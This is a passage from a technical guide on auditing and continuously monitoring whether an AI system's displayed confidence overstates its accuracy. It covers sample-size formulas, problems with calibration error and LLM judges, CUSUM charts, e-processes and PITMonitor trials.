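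The auditor then draws a random sample of answers from the log of everything the system displayed in the period, checks each answer, and records its outcome as 1 if right or 0 if wrong. Subtracting the outcome from the displayed confidence gives one difference per answer, and the average of these differences is the total gap. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from sample to sample, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of answers in the sample.

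Suppose the system displayed 85% on each of 400 sampled answers and 320 (80%) were right. The gap is 85 − 80 = +5 points. The standard deviation s is 40 points, so the standard error is 40/√400 = 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points. A one-sided 5% test for overconfidence raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points here. The 5-point gap is above that threshold, so the audit has found an upward bias.

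The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test on a sample whose size the auditor chose beforehand. Checking after every new answer and stopping at the first alarm would make false alarms much more common, so continuous monitoring needs other methods.

Auditors can also get the interval by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly resamples the audited answers and records how much the gap varies. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this for their hard multiple-choice test, and the intervals were entirely above zero for all 22 combinations of model and prompt. Five hundred questions were ample for gaps of 60 points or more, but smaller gaps need more care.

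### How many answers to check

The number of answers needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / b²

where b is the smallest bias worth detecting. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The value z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of an alarm when the bias really is b, and is 0.842 for 80% power. If every answer shows the same confidence, s² is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, or 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at 80% accuracy. A 5-point bias then needs 2.487² × 0.16 / 0.05², which is about 400 answers.

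| Bias to detect | Answers for one test at 5% | Answers per group for ten tests at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 190 |
| 5 points | 400 | 750 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4,700 |
| 1 point | 9,900 | 18,700 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many answers. Even with 400 answers, one audit in five will miss a true bias of 5 points, and reducing that to one in twenty takes about 690 answers. A small audit that detects no bias is therefore weak evidence that the display is sound. For example, if 100 answers show a gap of 5 points, the interval runs from about −3 to +13, which is compatible with both no bias and a serious one.

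An audit needs fewer checked answers to detect the same bias in a more accurate system, because the system's outcomes vary less. At 95% accuracy, about 330 answers are enough to detect a 3-point bias.

### Confidence bands and user groups

Opposite errors can cancel out in the overall gap, so the auditor repeats the calculation within bands of displayed confidence and within groups of users or questions. For example, on 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's confidence averaged 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%, a gap of +22 points. On 681 questions with three to five options, the gap was −5 points. Khan and Misri obtained these figures on synthetic items that a language model had written and labelled, so they are better evidence that errors can cancel out than of Laya's accuracy on real tickets.

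Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If ten separate groups are each tested at 5%, an unbiased system has a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. The table's last column uses this correction, and detecting a 5-point bias in any of ten groups then takes about 7,500 checked answers in total. Few organisations will pay for that many. A sensible compromise is to choose two or three groups beforehand, perhaps those for whom a wrong answer does most harm, and to draw a fresh sample if any other group shows a striking gap.

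A simple random sample may contain very few answers from a small group, so auditors often sample such groups more heavily. They then have to weight each group by its share of real traffic when they compute the overall gap. Otherwise, a group that supplies 5% of the traffic but half of the sample will get half of the weight in the result.

### Why calibration error makes a poor alarm

Expected calibration error (ECE) is poorly suited to this test, partly because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Some researchers report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy alongside ECE. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports it as calibration-in-the-large, where positive values indicate overconfidence.

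ECE is also above zero for a perfectly calibrated system, because of chance. Suppose such a system displays 80% on ten of the sampled answers, which form one bin. It will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time. Seven right and nine right both count as a 10-point gap, and because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these chance gaps cannot cancel across bins. The average gap is about 10 points in a bin of ten answers, against 1 point in a bin of 1,000.

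Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed the pattern of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 answers each and computed a 15-bin version of ECE on each sample. The results were systematically large, even though the model's true calibration error was zero. They conclude that an ECE above zero is not sufficient reason for alarm.

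In another simulation with a 5% false-alarm rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. The signed test needs about 2,500 answers to detect a 2-point bias and 400 to detect a 5-point bias. The comparison is rough because they measured miscalibration as a root mean square, but the signed test's task is easier because it tests for only one kind of error.

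An auditor who has to report ECE can simulate the values that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance. Khan and Misri did this for each group of questions and took the 95th percentile of the simulated values. It was about 0.05 for the group of 681 questions and 0.20 for a group of 25. An ECE of 0.15 would therefore be clear evidence of miscalibration in the larger group but not in the smaller one.

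The estimated ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a multiple-choice exam with different numbers of bins, and the results for 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13% in relative terms. The model mostly stated a few values, such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly could shift many answers into another bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers reduce the small-sample error. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction on some answers and measures how much it helps on others, so noise in the learned correction can lower the estimated calibration error but not inflate it.

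### Cumulative differences

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) recommends a method without bins. Sort the answers from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the total number of answers. Plotted against the share of answers covered, this total forms a line whose slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there. The line falls where the system is overconfident, rises where it is underconfident, and stays roughly flat where it is calibrated. It ends at the negative of the total gap between average confidence and accuracy.

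In the earlier example, the system answered 500 hard questions with 75% confidence and 65% accuracy, and 500 easy ones with 85% confidence and 95% accuracy. The total gap is zero, but the cumulative line falls to −0.05 over the hard questions before it returns to zero over the easy ones. If the system were calibrated, the standard deviation of the line's end point would be about 0.0126, so its lowest point is about four standard deviations from zero. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that, in large samples from a calibrated system, the largest excursion averages 1.25 standard deviations.

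Two numbers summarize the cumulative plot: the line's largest distance from zero and the distance between its highest and lowest points. Neither requires a choice of settings, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts as an advantage when regulators use a metric to check compliance. Both discard the sign, so an auditor looking for upward bias still has to check which way the line goes. The signed gap should remain the main test, with the cumulative plot used to check for errors that cancel out.

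### Estimating a correction

If the audit finds a bias, the log-odds correction that Franck and colleagues applied to their image classifier can describe its shape:

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

Here x is the displayed confidence, and g(x) is the corresponding chance of being right, estimated from the outcomes. The formula raises the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) to the power γ (gamma) and multiplies them by a constant δ (delta). When both γ and δ are 1, g(x) equals x.

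δ shifts the displayed figures by multiplying their odds. If γ is 1, a δ below 1 means that all the figures are too high. With δ at 0.6, a displayed 90% has its odds reduced from 9 to 5.4, which gives 84% (5.4/6.4). A displayed 60% corrects to 47%, but a displayed 99% corrects to 98%, so a uniform shift in odds is far from uniform in percentage points.

Gamma is a scale parameter, and a value below 1 means that the displayed figures are too extreme. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 1, a displayed 90% corresponds to a true probability of 75%, a displayed 10% corresponds to 25%, and 50% stays the same. Figures for confidence in an answer seldom go below 50%, so a low γ also means they are biased upward. If nearly all the displayed figures are between 85% and 95%, an auditor can hardly tell a low δ from a low γ, because many pairs of values fit about equally well.

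Franck and colleagues choose the δ and γ that make the observed outcomes most probable, a calculation about as complex as logistic regression. They then use a likelihood-ratio test to compare this fit with one where both parameters are set to 1. For their 10,000 images, the p-value was below 0.0001, so a calibrated classifier would almost never produce a discrepancy that large. The test also detects probabilities that are too low, so the direction of the error has to be read from the estimates of δ and γ.

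A displayed confidence of 100% breaks the calculation, because the formula leaves it at 100% for any δ and γ. Every correction then assigns zero probability to a wrong answer displayed at 100%, so a single one makes the fit fail. Language models do write 100%, so the auditor has to replace it with a value such as 99.5% before fitting, and the value chosen can affect the result.

One correction for the whole system can also worsen calibration when groups err in opposite directions. Khan and Misri divided all of Laya's raw values by a single temperature, and ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. A separate temperature for each group of questions cut the average of the groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073.

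### Samples that are not random and outcomes that are missing

All of these calculations assume that the checked answers represent the rest. Answers that users complained about contain too many errors and will exaggerate the bias, while answers that users left uncorrected contain too few errors.

Several answers from one conversation or document also give the auditor less information than the same number from separate ones, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If an audit takes five answers from each conversation and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, from 400 answers to 720. An auditor can allow for this when bootstrapping by resampling whole conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, similarly resampled whole papers instead of single pairs of review comments.

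Missing outcomes are harder to deal with because they can hide a bias completely. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence on 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points. Staff can establish outcomes for only 600 answers, mostly the simple cases, and 540 of those are right, so the measured gap is zero. Collecting more answers in the same way would narrow the interval around zero without bringing the estimate closer to the true gap.

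If all 400 unresolved answers were right, accuracy would be 94%, and if all were wrong, it would be 54%, so the gap is between −4 and +36 points. The width of this range always equals the share of missing outcomes. Even with 5% missing, the range is 5 points wide, as large as the bias that a 400-answer audit is meant to find. Sampling 400 answers and pursuing every outcome is therefore better than sampling 1,000 and accepting whichever outcomes are easy to get.

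A sample also becomes selective when some responses lack a confidence figure. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, computes accuracy over all responses but its confidence measures only over those with a valid figure, so the difference between its average confidence and average accuracy is not the gap for the whole sample.

### Errors by the judge

A person or a model has to decide whether each answer was right. People accept high-confidence recommendations more readily, so human reviewers should not see the system's stated confidence while they judge. Many organisations now use a language model as the judge because it is cheap, but its mistakes can hide a bias in the system's confidence or make one appear where there is none.

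A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose a judge passes 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. It checks 1,000 answers, each displayed with 90% confidence, of which 800 are right. It passes 768 of the right answers and 150 of the 200 wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 91.8%. The system therefore looks underconfident by about 2 points when it is overconfident by 10.

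A judge's errors can also make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overestimates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and underestimates it when the figure is higher. If it checked a system that was right 95% of the time, it would report 87%, and a perfectly calibrated confidence display would appear 8 points too high.

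If the judge's two rates are known, a formula from medical testing recovers the true accuracy:

accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient judge this is (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168/0.21, or 80%, which is correct. But dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the numerator by nearly five. Even if both rates are known exactly, the 95% interval from 1,000 judged answers extends about 8 points either side of the estimate. If the auditor had put specificity at 20% instead of 25%, the formula would have given 74%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

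The auditor has to estimate both rates from answers that people have also checked, so the judge may not save any work. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with estimating accuracy from the same human checks alone. Their condition implies that, when 80% of the answers are right, a judge has to classify about 89% of the right answers and 89% of the wrong ones correctly before it helps, even if it can judge unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. For an audit of 400 answers, it will often be simpler to have people check all 400.

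The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the human-checked answers as on the rest. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger human-checked sample narrows the interval but does not remove this assumption. For example, a judge whose error rates were measured on easy billing questions may be much more lenient on hard medical ones.

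Extra judges add less information than independent ones would, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries of copies of one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

If a judge passes every answer, the correction formula returns an accuracy of 100% or more, whatever the true accuracy is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate's result depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks, not on those notes. An auditor who relied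 on that gate for outcomes would have recorded every conversation as a success.

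## Checking every answer as it arrives: the statistics of continuous monitoring

A team that repeats an audit every week on fresh answers takes a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. After 14 weeks, an unbiased system has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of having triggered at least one. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. If the team instead retests the whole growing sample after each answer, the risk grows more slowly because the tests overlap, but it still approaches certainty if the testing goes on long enough.

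*Who Drifted* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from monitoring language-model evaluations on data streams in which nothing had changed. A repeated z-test on the most recent observations raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process, explained below, did so in about 3%.

Checking less often can miss a real bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point would be invalid, because she chose its timing after seeing the data. But if she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may cancel out the first, and the planned test will detect neither. She needs a test that is valid whenever she runs it.

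### Two limits on false alarms

Designers of continuous monitors limit false alarms in one of two ways. The older way is to control the *average run length*, the average number of answers until a false alarm when there is no bias. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes it as a central measure since the early industrial control charts. A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 answers will eventually raise a false alarm, and the designer controls only how often this happens.

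The stricter measure is the *lifetime false-alarm probability*, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. Keeping this below 5% usually makes the monitor slower to detect a bias that starts late. Which measure to use depends on what happens after an alarm. One false alarm a year may be acceptable if an engineer spends an afternoon looking into it, but the stricter limit is easier to justify if an alarm takes a product offline.

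### The calibration CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954, and it became a standard tool of quality control. Franck and colleagues adapted it to probability forecasts. Their chart keeps a running total of evidence for one bias, which the user must specify beforehand using the log-odds correction described for audits. Setting δ to 0.6, for example, tests whether answers displayed with 90% confidence are correct 84% of the time rather than 90%.

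After each outcome, the software calculates

W = ln(probability of this outcome under the specified bias / probability if the display is calibrated)

For a displayed 90%, a right answer gives ln(0.844/0.90), or −0.065, and a wrong one gives ln(0.156/0.10), or +0.446. The software adds W to the running total S and resets the total to zero if it would otherwise go negative:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

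One wrong answer lifts the total from zero to 0.446, and seven right answers in a row bring it back. The total therefore tends to climb when accuracy is below 87.4%, or about one wrong answer in eight. A system that displays 90% and is right 88% of the time overstates its confidence, but this chart will be slow to detect it because the system's answers are, on average, evidence that the display is calibrated. Franck and colleagues advise choosing the smallest departure from calibration that would be important to detect quickly. Earlier work on charts for surgical outcomes tested for a halving or doubling of the odds. Halving the odds would mean testing a displayed 90% against 82%.

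The size of each step also depends on the displayed confidence. With δ still at 0.6, a wrong answer adds 0.504 if displayed at 99% and 0.274 if displayed at 60%. A right answer subtracts 0.007 at 99% and 0.236 at 60%.

The reset keeps a good record from delaying the detection of a later problem. Without it, 1,000 calibrated answers displayed at 90% would bring the total to about −13.5 on average, and a new bias would have to offset that deficit before the total could turn positive.

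An alarm also requires an upper limit for S. Since the steps vary with the displayed confidence, Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at every time point by simulation:

1. The computer draws thousands of imaginary outcomes for the current answers, as if the displayed probabilities were exactly right.
2. It calculates W for each imaginary outcome and adds it to a total drawn from the simulated charts that stayed below the previous limit.
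3. It sets the new limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated totals, such as 0.5%, exceeds it.

A calibrated system then has about the same small chance of a false alarm at each time point, given that none has occurred so far. If that chance is 0.5%, the first false alarm comes after 200 time points on average, but it has a 50% chance of coming within 138 and a 10% chance of coming within 21, so the average run length is a poor guide to when it will come. Franck and colleagues used a much lower rate of 1 in 100,000 for their image classifier. At that rate, a monitor that checks 10,000 answers one at a time has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

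Each chart tests for an error in one direction. For confidence in an answer, a chart with δ below 1 tests whether the displayed figures are too high, and a chart with γ below 1 tests whether they are too extreme. In the image experiment, two of four charts missed a loss of calibration that the other two detected. A user who doesn't know what form the bias will take can run several charts, but each adds false alarms, so the false-alarm rate of each chart has to be lower.

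The chart compares outcomes with the displayed confidence, so it also rises if that confidence was biased at launch. After an initial recalibration, an alarm points to a new problem.

### A one-sided e-process

An e-process is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets on each answer that the system is overconfident. If the system is not overconfident, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the sceptic, so growth in the sceptic's wealth is evidence of overconfidence.

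For yes-or-no outcomes, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a simple form of the bet. Let d be the displayed confidence and y the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each outcome, the software multiplies the running total by

1 + λ(d − y)

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the bet. A wrong answer raises the total and a right one lowers it. To test for upward bias only, λ has to be positive. It may change from answer to answer, provided that the software sets it before the outcome is known.

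Suppose that the answer's true chance of being right is q. The average multiplier is then

q × [1 − λ(1 − d)] + (1 − q) × [1 + λd] = 1 + λ(d − q)

If the system is not overconfident, q is at least d and the average multiplier is at most 1. The total starts at 1, so its expected value never exceeds 1, whatever mixture of confidences the system displays.

This limits false alarms, by a result called Ville's inequality. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, a system that is not overconfident has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering one. To see why, suppose that more than 5% of such systems reached 20 and that betting on each stopped there. Those systems alone would bring the average total above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The limit holds for any number of answers, so staff may look at the total after every one.

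With λ at 1 and a display of 90%, a right answer multiplies the total by 0.9 and a wrong one by 1.9. If the system is in fact right 80% of the time, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 1.9 = 0.044

per answer. Reaching 20 requires a rise of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 68 answers. Individual runs vary widely around that figure.

This bet is closely related to the CUSUM chart. Henzi and colleagues show that each value of λ is equivalent to testing the displayed probability against one specific alternative. At a display of 90%, λ = 1 tests against 81%, because the bet's multipliers are 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.19/0.10 = 1.9 for a wrong one. The CUSUM steps of −0.065 and +0.446 are the logarithms of 0.9375 and 1.5625, the multipliers for λ = 0.625. The two methods use the same kind of evidence but differ in how they treat a long good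 record and set the alarm limit.

### Choosing the size of the bet

With a large λ, the monitor detects large biases quickly but may never detect small ones. When λ is 1 and the displayed confidence is 90%, the total typically shrinks if accuracy is above 86%, so a 3-point bias would probably go undetected. Reducing λ to 1/3 makes the bet match an accuracy of 87%. The monitor can then detect the 3-point bias after about 650 answers, but it needs 118 answers instead of 68 to detect a 10-point bias.

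λ also has an upper limit of 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for a display of 90%. At the limit, a single right answer multiplies the total by zero, and no later evidence can revive it. Arnold and colleagues guard against zeros by holding back part of the money from each bet. A display of 100%, which breaks the log-odds fit used in audits, causes no trouble here. With λ at 1, a right answer displayed at 100% leaves the total unchanged and a wrong one doubles it.

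The user can combine several values of λ, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process. For example, the software can run one total with λ = 1 and another with λ = 1/3, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20. In the worst case, one total is near zero and the other has to reach 40, which raises the delay from 68 to about 84 answers for the 10-point bias and from 650 to about 800 for the 3-point bias. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses such mixtures because the size of a future change is usually unknown.

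The software can also learn the bet from past answers. Henzi and colleagues estimate from the outcomes so far how often answers at each confidence level are right, and use that estimate as the alternative hypothesis for the next answer.

Averaging also works across groups of users or questions. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that averaging needs no correction for multiple tests, even if the groups' results are related. If one of ten groups has the 10-point bias and the other nine groups' totals have shrunk to almost nothing, the biased group's total must reach 200, which takes about 120 of its answers. A single pooled total might never reveal the bias if the groups' errors cancel out.

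### The cost of a good record

A plain e-process reacts slowly to a bias that starts late. Suppose the system displays 90% and is right 90% of the time for its first 1,000 answers. The logarithm of the total falls by about 0.031 per answer, so after 1,000 answers the total will typically be around 5 in 100 trillion. (Its expected value is still 1, because a few very unlikely sequences would produce enormous totals.) If accuracy then drops to 80%, the total will take about 695 answers to return to its starting value and another 68 to reach 20.

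The remedy is to keep starting new bets. In principle, the software starts a fresh e-process at every answer and combines them all, so one of them always begins just when the bias does. In practice it needs to store only one number. Shin and colleagues describe two versions. The first uses the rule

total(new) = multiplier × max(total(old), 1)

which is the CUSUM reset in multiplied form. The second, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds up all the restarted bets:

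total(new) = multiplier × (total(old) + 1)

With restarts, the sceptic receives new money at every step, so a total of 20 is no longer strong evidence. An alarm threshold of 20 would guarantee only that the first false alarm comes after at least 20 answers on average. To guarantee an average run length of 10,000, the threshold has to be 10,000. The chance of a false alarm within the first 500 answers is then at most 500/10,000, or 5%.

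A lifetime limit is still possible if later restarts receive less and less money. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give each restart a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. For example, the bet that starts at answer t can have weight 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. A bet that starts at answer 1,001 then has a weight of about one in a million and must grow about 20-million-fold to raise an alarm. Because the total grows exponentially under a bias, the delay increases only with the logarithm of the starting time.

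The table gives approximate delays for a display of 90%, an accuracy of 80% once the bias begins, and λ = 1.

| Version | Alarm threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Delay if biased from the start | Delay if biased after 1,000 calibrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running total | 20 | At most 5% over its lifetime | 68 answers | 763 answers |
| Weighted restarts | 20 | At most 5% over its lifetime | 84 answers | 380 answers |
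| Restarts with the CUSUM reset | 10,000 | Average run length of at least 10,000 | 209 answers | 209 answers |

Weighted restarts are the best default for a monitor with a lifetime limit, since they need 16 more answers to detect a bias that was there at launch but almost 400 fewer to detect one that starts after 1,000 answers.

### Clusters, late outcomes and trivial biases

The false-alarm guarantee requires each answer to have at least its displayed chance of being right, given everything known beforehand. This is a stronger condition than calibration on average, but it does not require the answers to be independent. Valentin makes the same point about his own e-process monitor.

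Clusters of errors can break this condition. Suppose a system reads five fields from each invoice, displays 90% confidence for each, and gets all five wrong on one invoice in ten and all five right on the others. It is right 90% of the time, but with λ at 1, a single bad invoice multiplies the total by 1.9⁵, or about 25, which can trigger an alarm by itself. Placing one bet per invoice, using the average confidence and average outcome of its five fields, solves this because a bad invoice then multiplies the total by only 1.9.

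Late outcomes cause a similar problem when neighbouring predictions share causes. If a forecaster predicts the weather seven days ahead every day, for example, six more forecasts have been issued by the time Monday's turns out wrong, and the same unexpected storm may make several of them wrong too. Arnold and colleagues deal with this by splitting the stream, in this example into one running total for each day of the week. They average the highest value that each total has reached and require a higher threshold, which for seven totals is about 106 instead of 20. A chatbot's answers to unrelated questions don't need this adjustment, and the software can place the bets in the order of the answers as outcomes arrive.

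No real system is perfectly calibrated, so a monitor that runs for years will also detect biases too small to matter. Valentin recommends that engineers set a tolerance in advance, typically 1 to 5 points. The e-process then bets against the displayed confidence minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the software treats a displayed 90% as 88%, so the total grows in expectation only if accuracy is below 88%. This raises the delay in detecting the 10-point bias from 68 to about 125 answers.

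None of these adjustments corrects for unrepresentative outcomes, which mislead a monitor just as they mislead an audit.

### PITMonitor

Farran's method, PITMonitor, tests whether calibration has changed. It starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that a forecast assigned to results at or below the one that occurred. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C and the forecast gave a 30% chance of 20°C or lower, the PIT is 0.30. For a calibrated forecaster, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

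Farran developed and tested the method on numerical predictions. Arnold and colleagues add a random draw to the definition of the PIT so that it also works for answers that are either right or wrong. For an answer displayed at 90%, a wrong answer gives a random number between 0 and 0.1, and a right one gives a random number between 0.1 and 1. If 90% of such answers are right, the numbers are evenly spread. If only 80% are right, a fifth of them fall below 0.1.

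PITMonitor then takes four steps for each new outcome:

1. *Rank.* It counts how many PITs so far, including the new one, are no larger than the new one. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The software converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment that makes the scale continuous.
2. *Bet.* It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, 100 in Farran's experiments, and bets that new ranks will fall where earlier ones did. Each bin starts with a count of 1. After 900 outcomes the counts add up to 1,000, so a bin with a count of 20 pays 100 × 20/1,000, or 2, and one with a count of 5 pays 0.5. If nothing has changed, the average payoff is 1.
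3. *Combine.* It multiplies the payoffs into a running total with weighted restarts, using the weights 1/(t(t + 1)) described above.
4. *Compare.* It raises an alarm if the total reaches 20, which keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below 5%.

After an alarm, the software estimates when the change occurred. It tries every possible starting point and picks the one after which the ranks look least evenly spread.

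The signal fades because new PITs join the sample that later ones are ranked against. Suppose every answer is displayed with 90% confidence, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after the first 1,000 answers. At first, twice as many PITs as before fall in the lowest tenth, so a perfectly informed bet on low ranks could pay 2. After another 1,000 answers, 15% of the sample lies in that region, and the same bet could pay only about 1.33. The histogram also adapts slowly to the new pattern after a long stable period. If the signal fades before the total reaches 20, PITMonitor may never raise an alarm. Farran suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the histogram. Sensitivity is also low at the start, until there have been roughly as many outcomes as bins.

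### Tests for bias and tests for change

PITMonitor's false-alarm guarantee covers any system whose PITs keep the same distribution, even or not. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence but has been right 80% of the time since launch. A fifth of its PITs have always been below 0.1, so the ranks of new PITs are evenly spread, the bets win nothing, and PITMonitor raises no alarm except by chance. If a developer then fixes the bias by raising accuracy to 90%, the improvement in calibration may set off an alarm. Farran acknowledges this and suggests checking the PITs after an alarm to see whether calibration got better or worse.

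A changing mix of questions can have the same effect. If hard questions become more common, as in the earlier example, the distribution of PITs shifts, and PITMonitor could flag the shift as a change in calibration.

Arnold and colleagues use PITs to test for bias instead. They bet directly against an even spread of PITs, so their method can detect a miscalibration that has been there since launch. They also describe a one-sided version, in which the payoff steadily rises or falls as the PIT goes from 0 to 1. A test for upward bias has to pay more for low PITs. Paying 1.9 for PITs below 0.1 and 0.9 for those above it gives exactly the same multipliers as the e-process for a display of 90%.

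The direction of the test has to be chosen in advance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the restarted bets of Shin and colleagues require two separate, prespecified groups of possibilities, such as a mean of at most zero before the change and above zero afterwards. Overconfidence fits this description, because the average of displayed confidence minus outcome is at most zero in an acceptable system. A test for any change at all has no such dividing line. Saha and Ramdas point out that such a test cannot distinguish data that changed at the very start from data that never changed. They also show that, if the test has a lifetime limit on false alarms, there is always some chance that it will never detect a real change.

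Franck and colleagues note that the Page–Hinkley test, popular in drift-detection software, is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM chart. But users of the test usually compare new data with the average of all the data so far, and so miss a constant bias, whereas quality-control charts use a fixed target or an estimate from an initial period.

Some monitors deliberately ignore whether predictions are too high or too low overall. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether predicted loan risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, after removing the effect of the total number of defaults each month. Its monitor therefore cannot detect an error that raises every predicted risk by the same amount in log-odds.

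The main monitor for upward bias in a confidence display should therefore compare outcomes with the displayed figures. Running PITMonitor alongside it can help to date a problem. An alarm from both suggests that calibration has changed. If only the e-process raises an alarm, the bias may have been present since launch, or PITMonitor may have missed a gradual or late change.

| Method | Main assumptions | False-alarm guarantee | What it can detect |
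|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM | Outcomes are independent given the displayed figures; the user specifies a bias in advance | A chosen chance of a false alarm at each time point, set by simulation | Bias in the specified direction, from launch or later; slow if the bias is much smaller than specified |
| One-sided e-process, one running total | In an acceptable system, each answer has at least its displayed chance of being right, given the past | At most 5% over its lifetime with a threshold of 20 | Upward bias, fastest if present from launch; slow after a long calibrated period |
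| One-sided e-process with restarts | Same as for one running total | A minimum average run length, or a lifetime limit if the restarts are weighted | Upward bias from launch or later |
| PITMonitor | While nothing changes, PITs are independent and keep the same distribution | At most 5% over its lifetime with a threshold of 20 | Lasting changes in calibration, including improvements; cannot detect a constant bias |

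## Trials of monitors on simulated and replayed data

The detection delays calculated so far assume a display that always shows 90% and an accuracy that drops once and stays down. To test monitors on messier data, researchers generate or replay a stream of forecasts and outcomes and change it at a chosen moment. An alarm before the change is false, and the time from the change to a later alarm is the detection delay.

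### PITMonitor against seven change detectors

Farran ran PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor tests whether new outcomes rank evenly among earlier ones. A neural network predicted a number and an uncertainty range for each observation. The network was well calibrated before the change, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01.

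The trial covered three kinds of change. The abrupt change affected all the data at once. In the gradual change, old and new data alternated at random for 500 observations, and after that all the data were new. The local change affected only some inputs at first and then spread in further steps.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from river, a Python library for data streams. The most successful was ADWIN, a general change detector that keeps a window of recent data and compares its older and newer parts. The table gives mean delays, measured in number of observations.

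| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 (no alarm in 42% of streams) |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 (no alarm in 69% of streams) |

PITMonitor's detection rate was 96.2% for each of the three kinds of change, and the other 3.8% of streams had false alarms. Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm could not count as a detection. PITMonitor therefore detected the change in every stream without a false alarm. So did ADWIN, with a detection rate of 99.1% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

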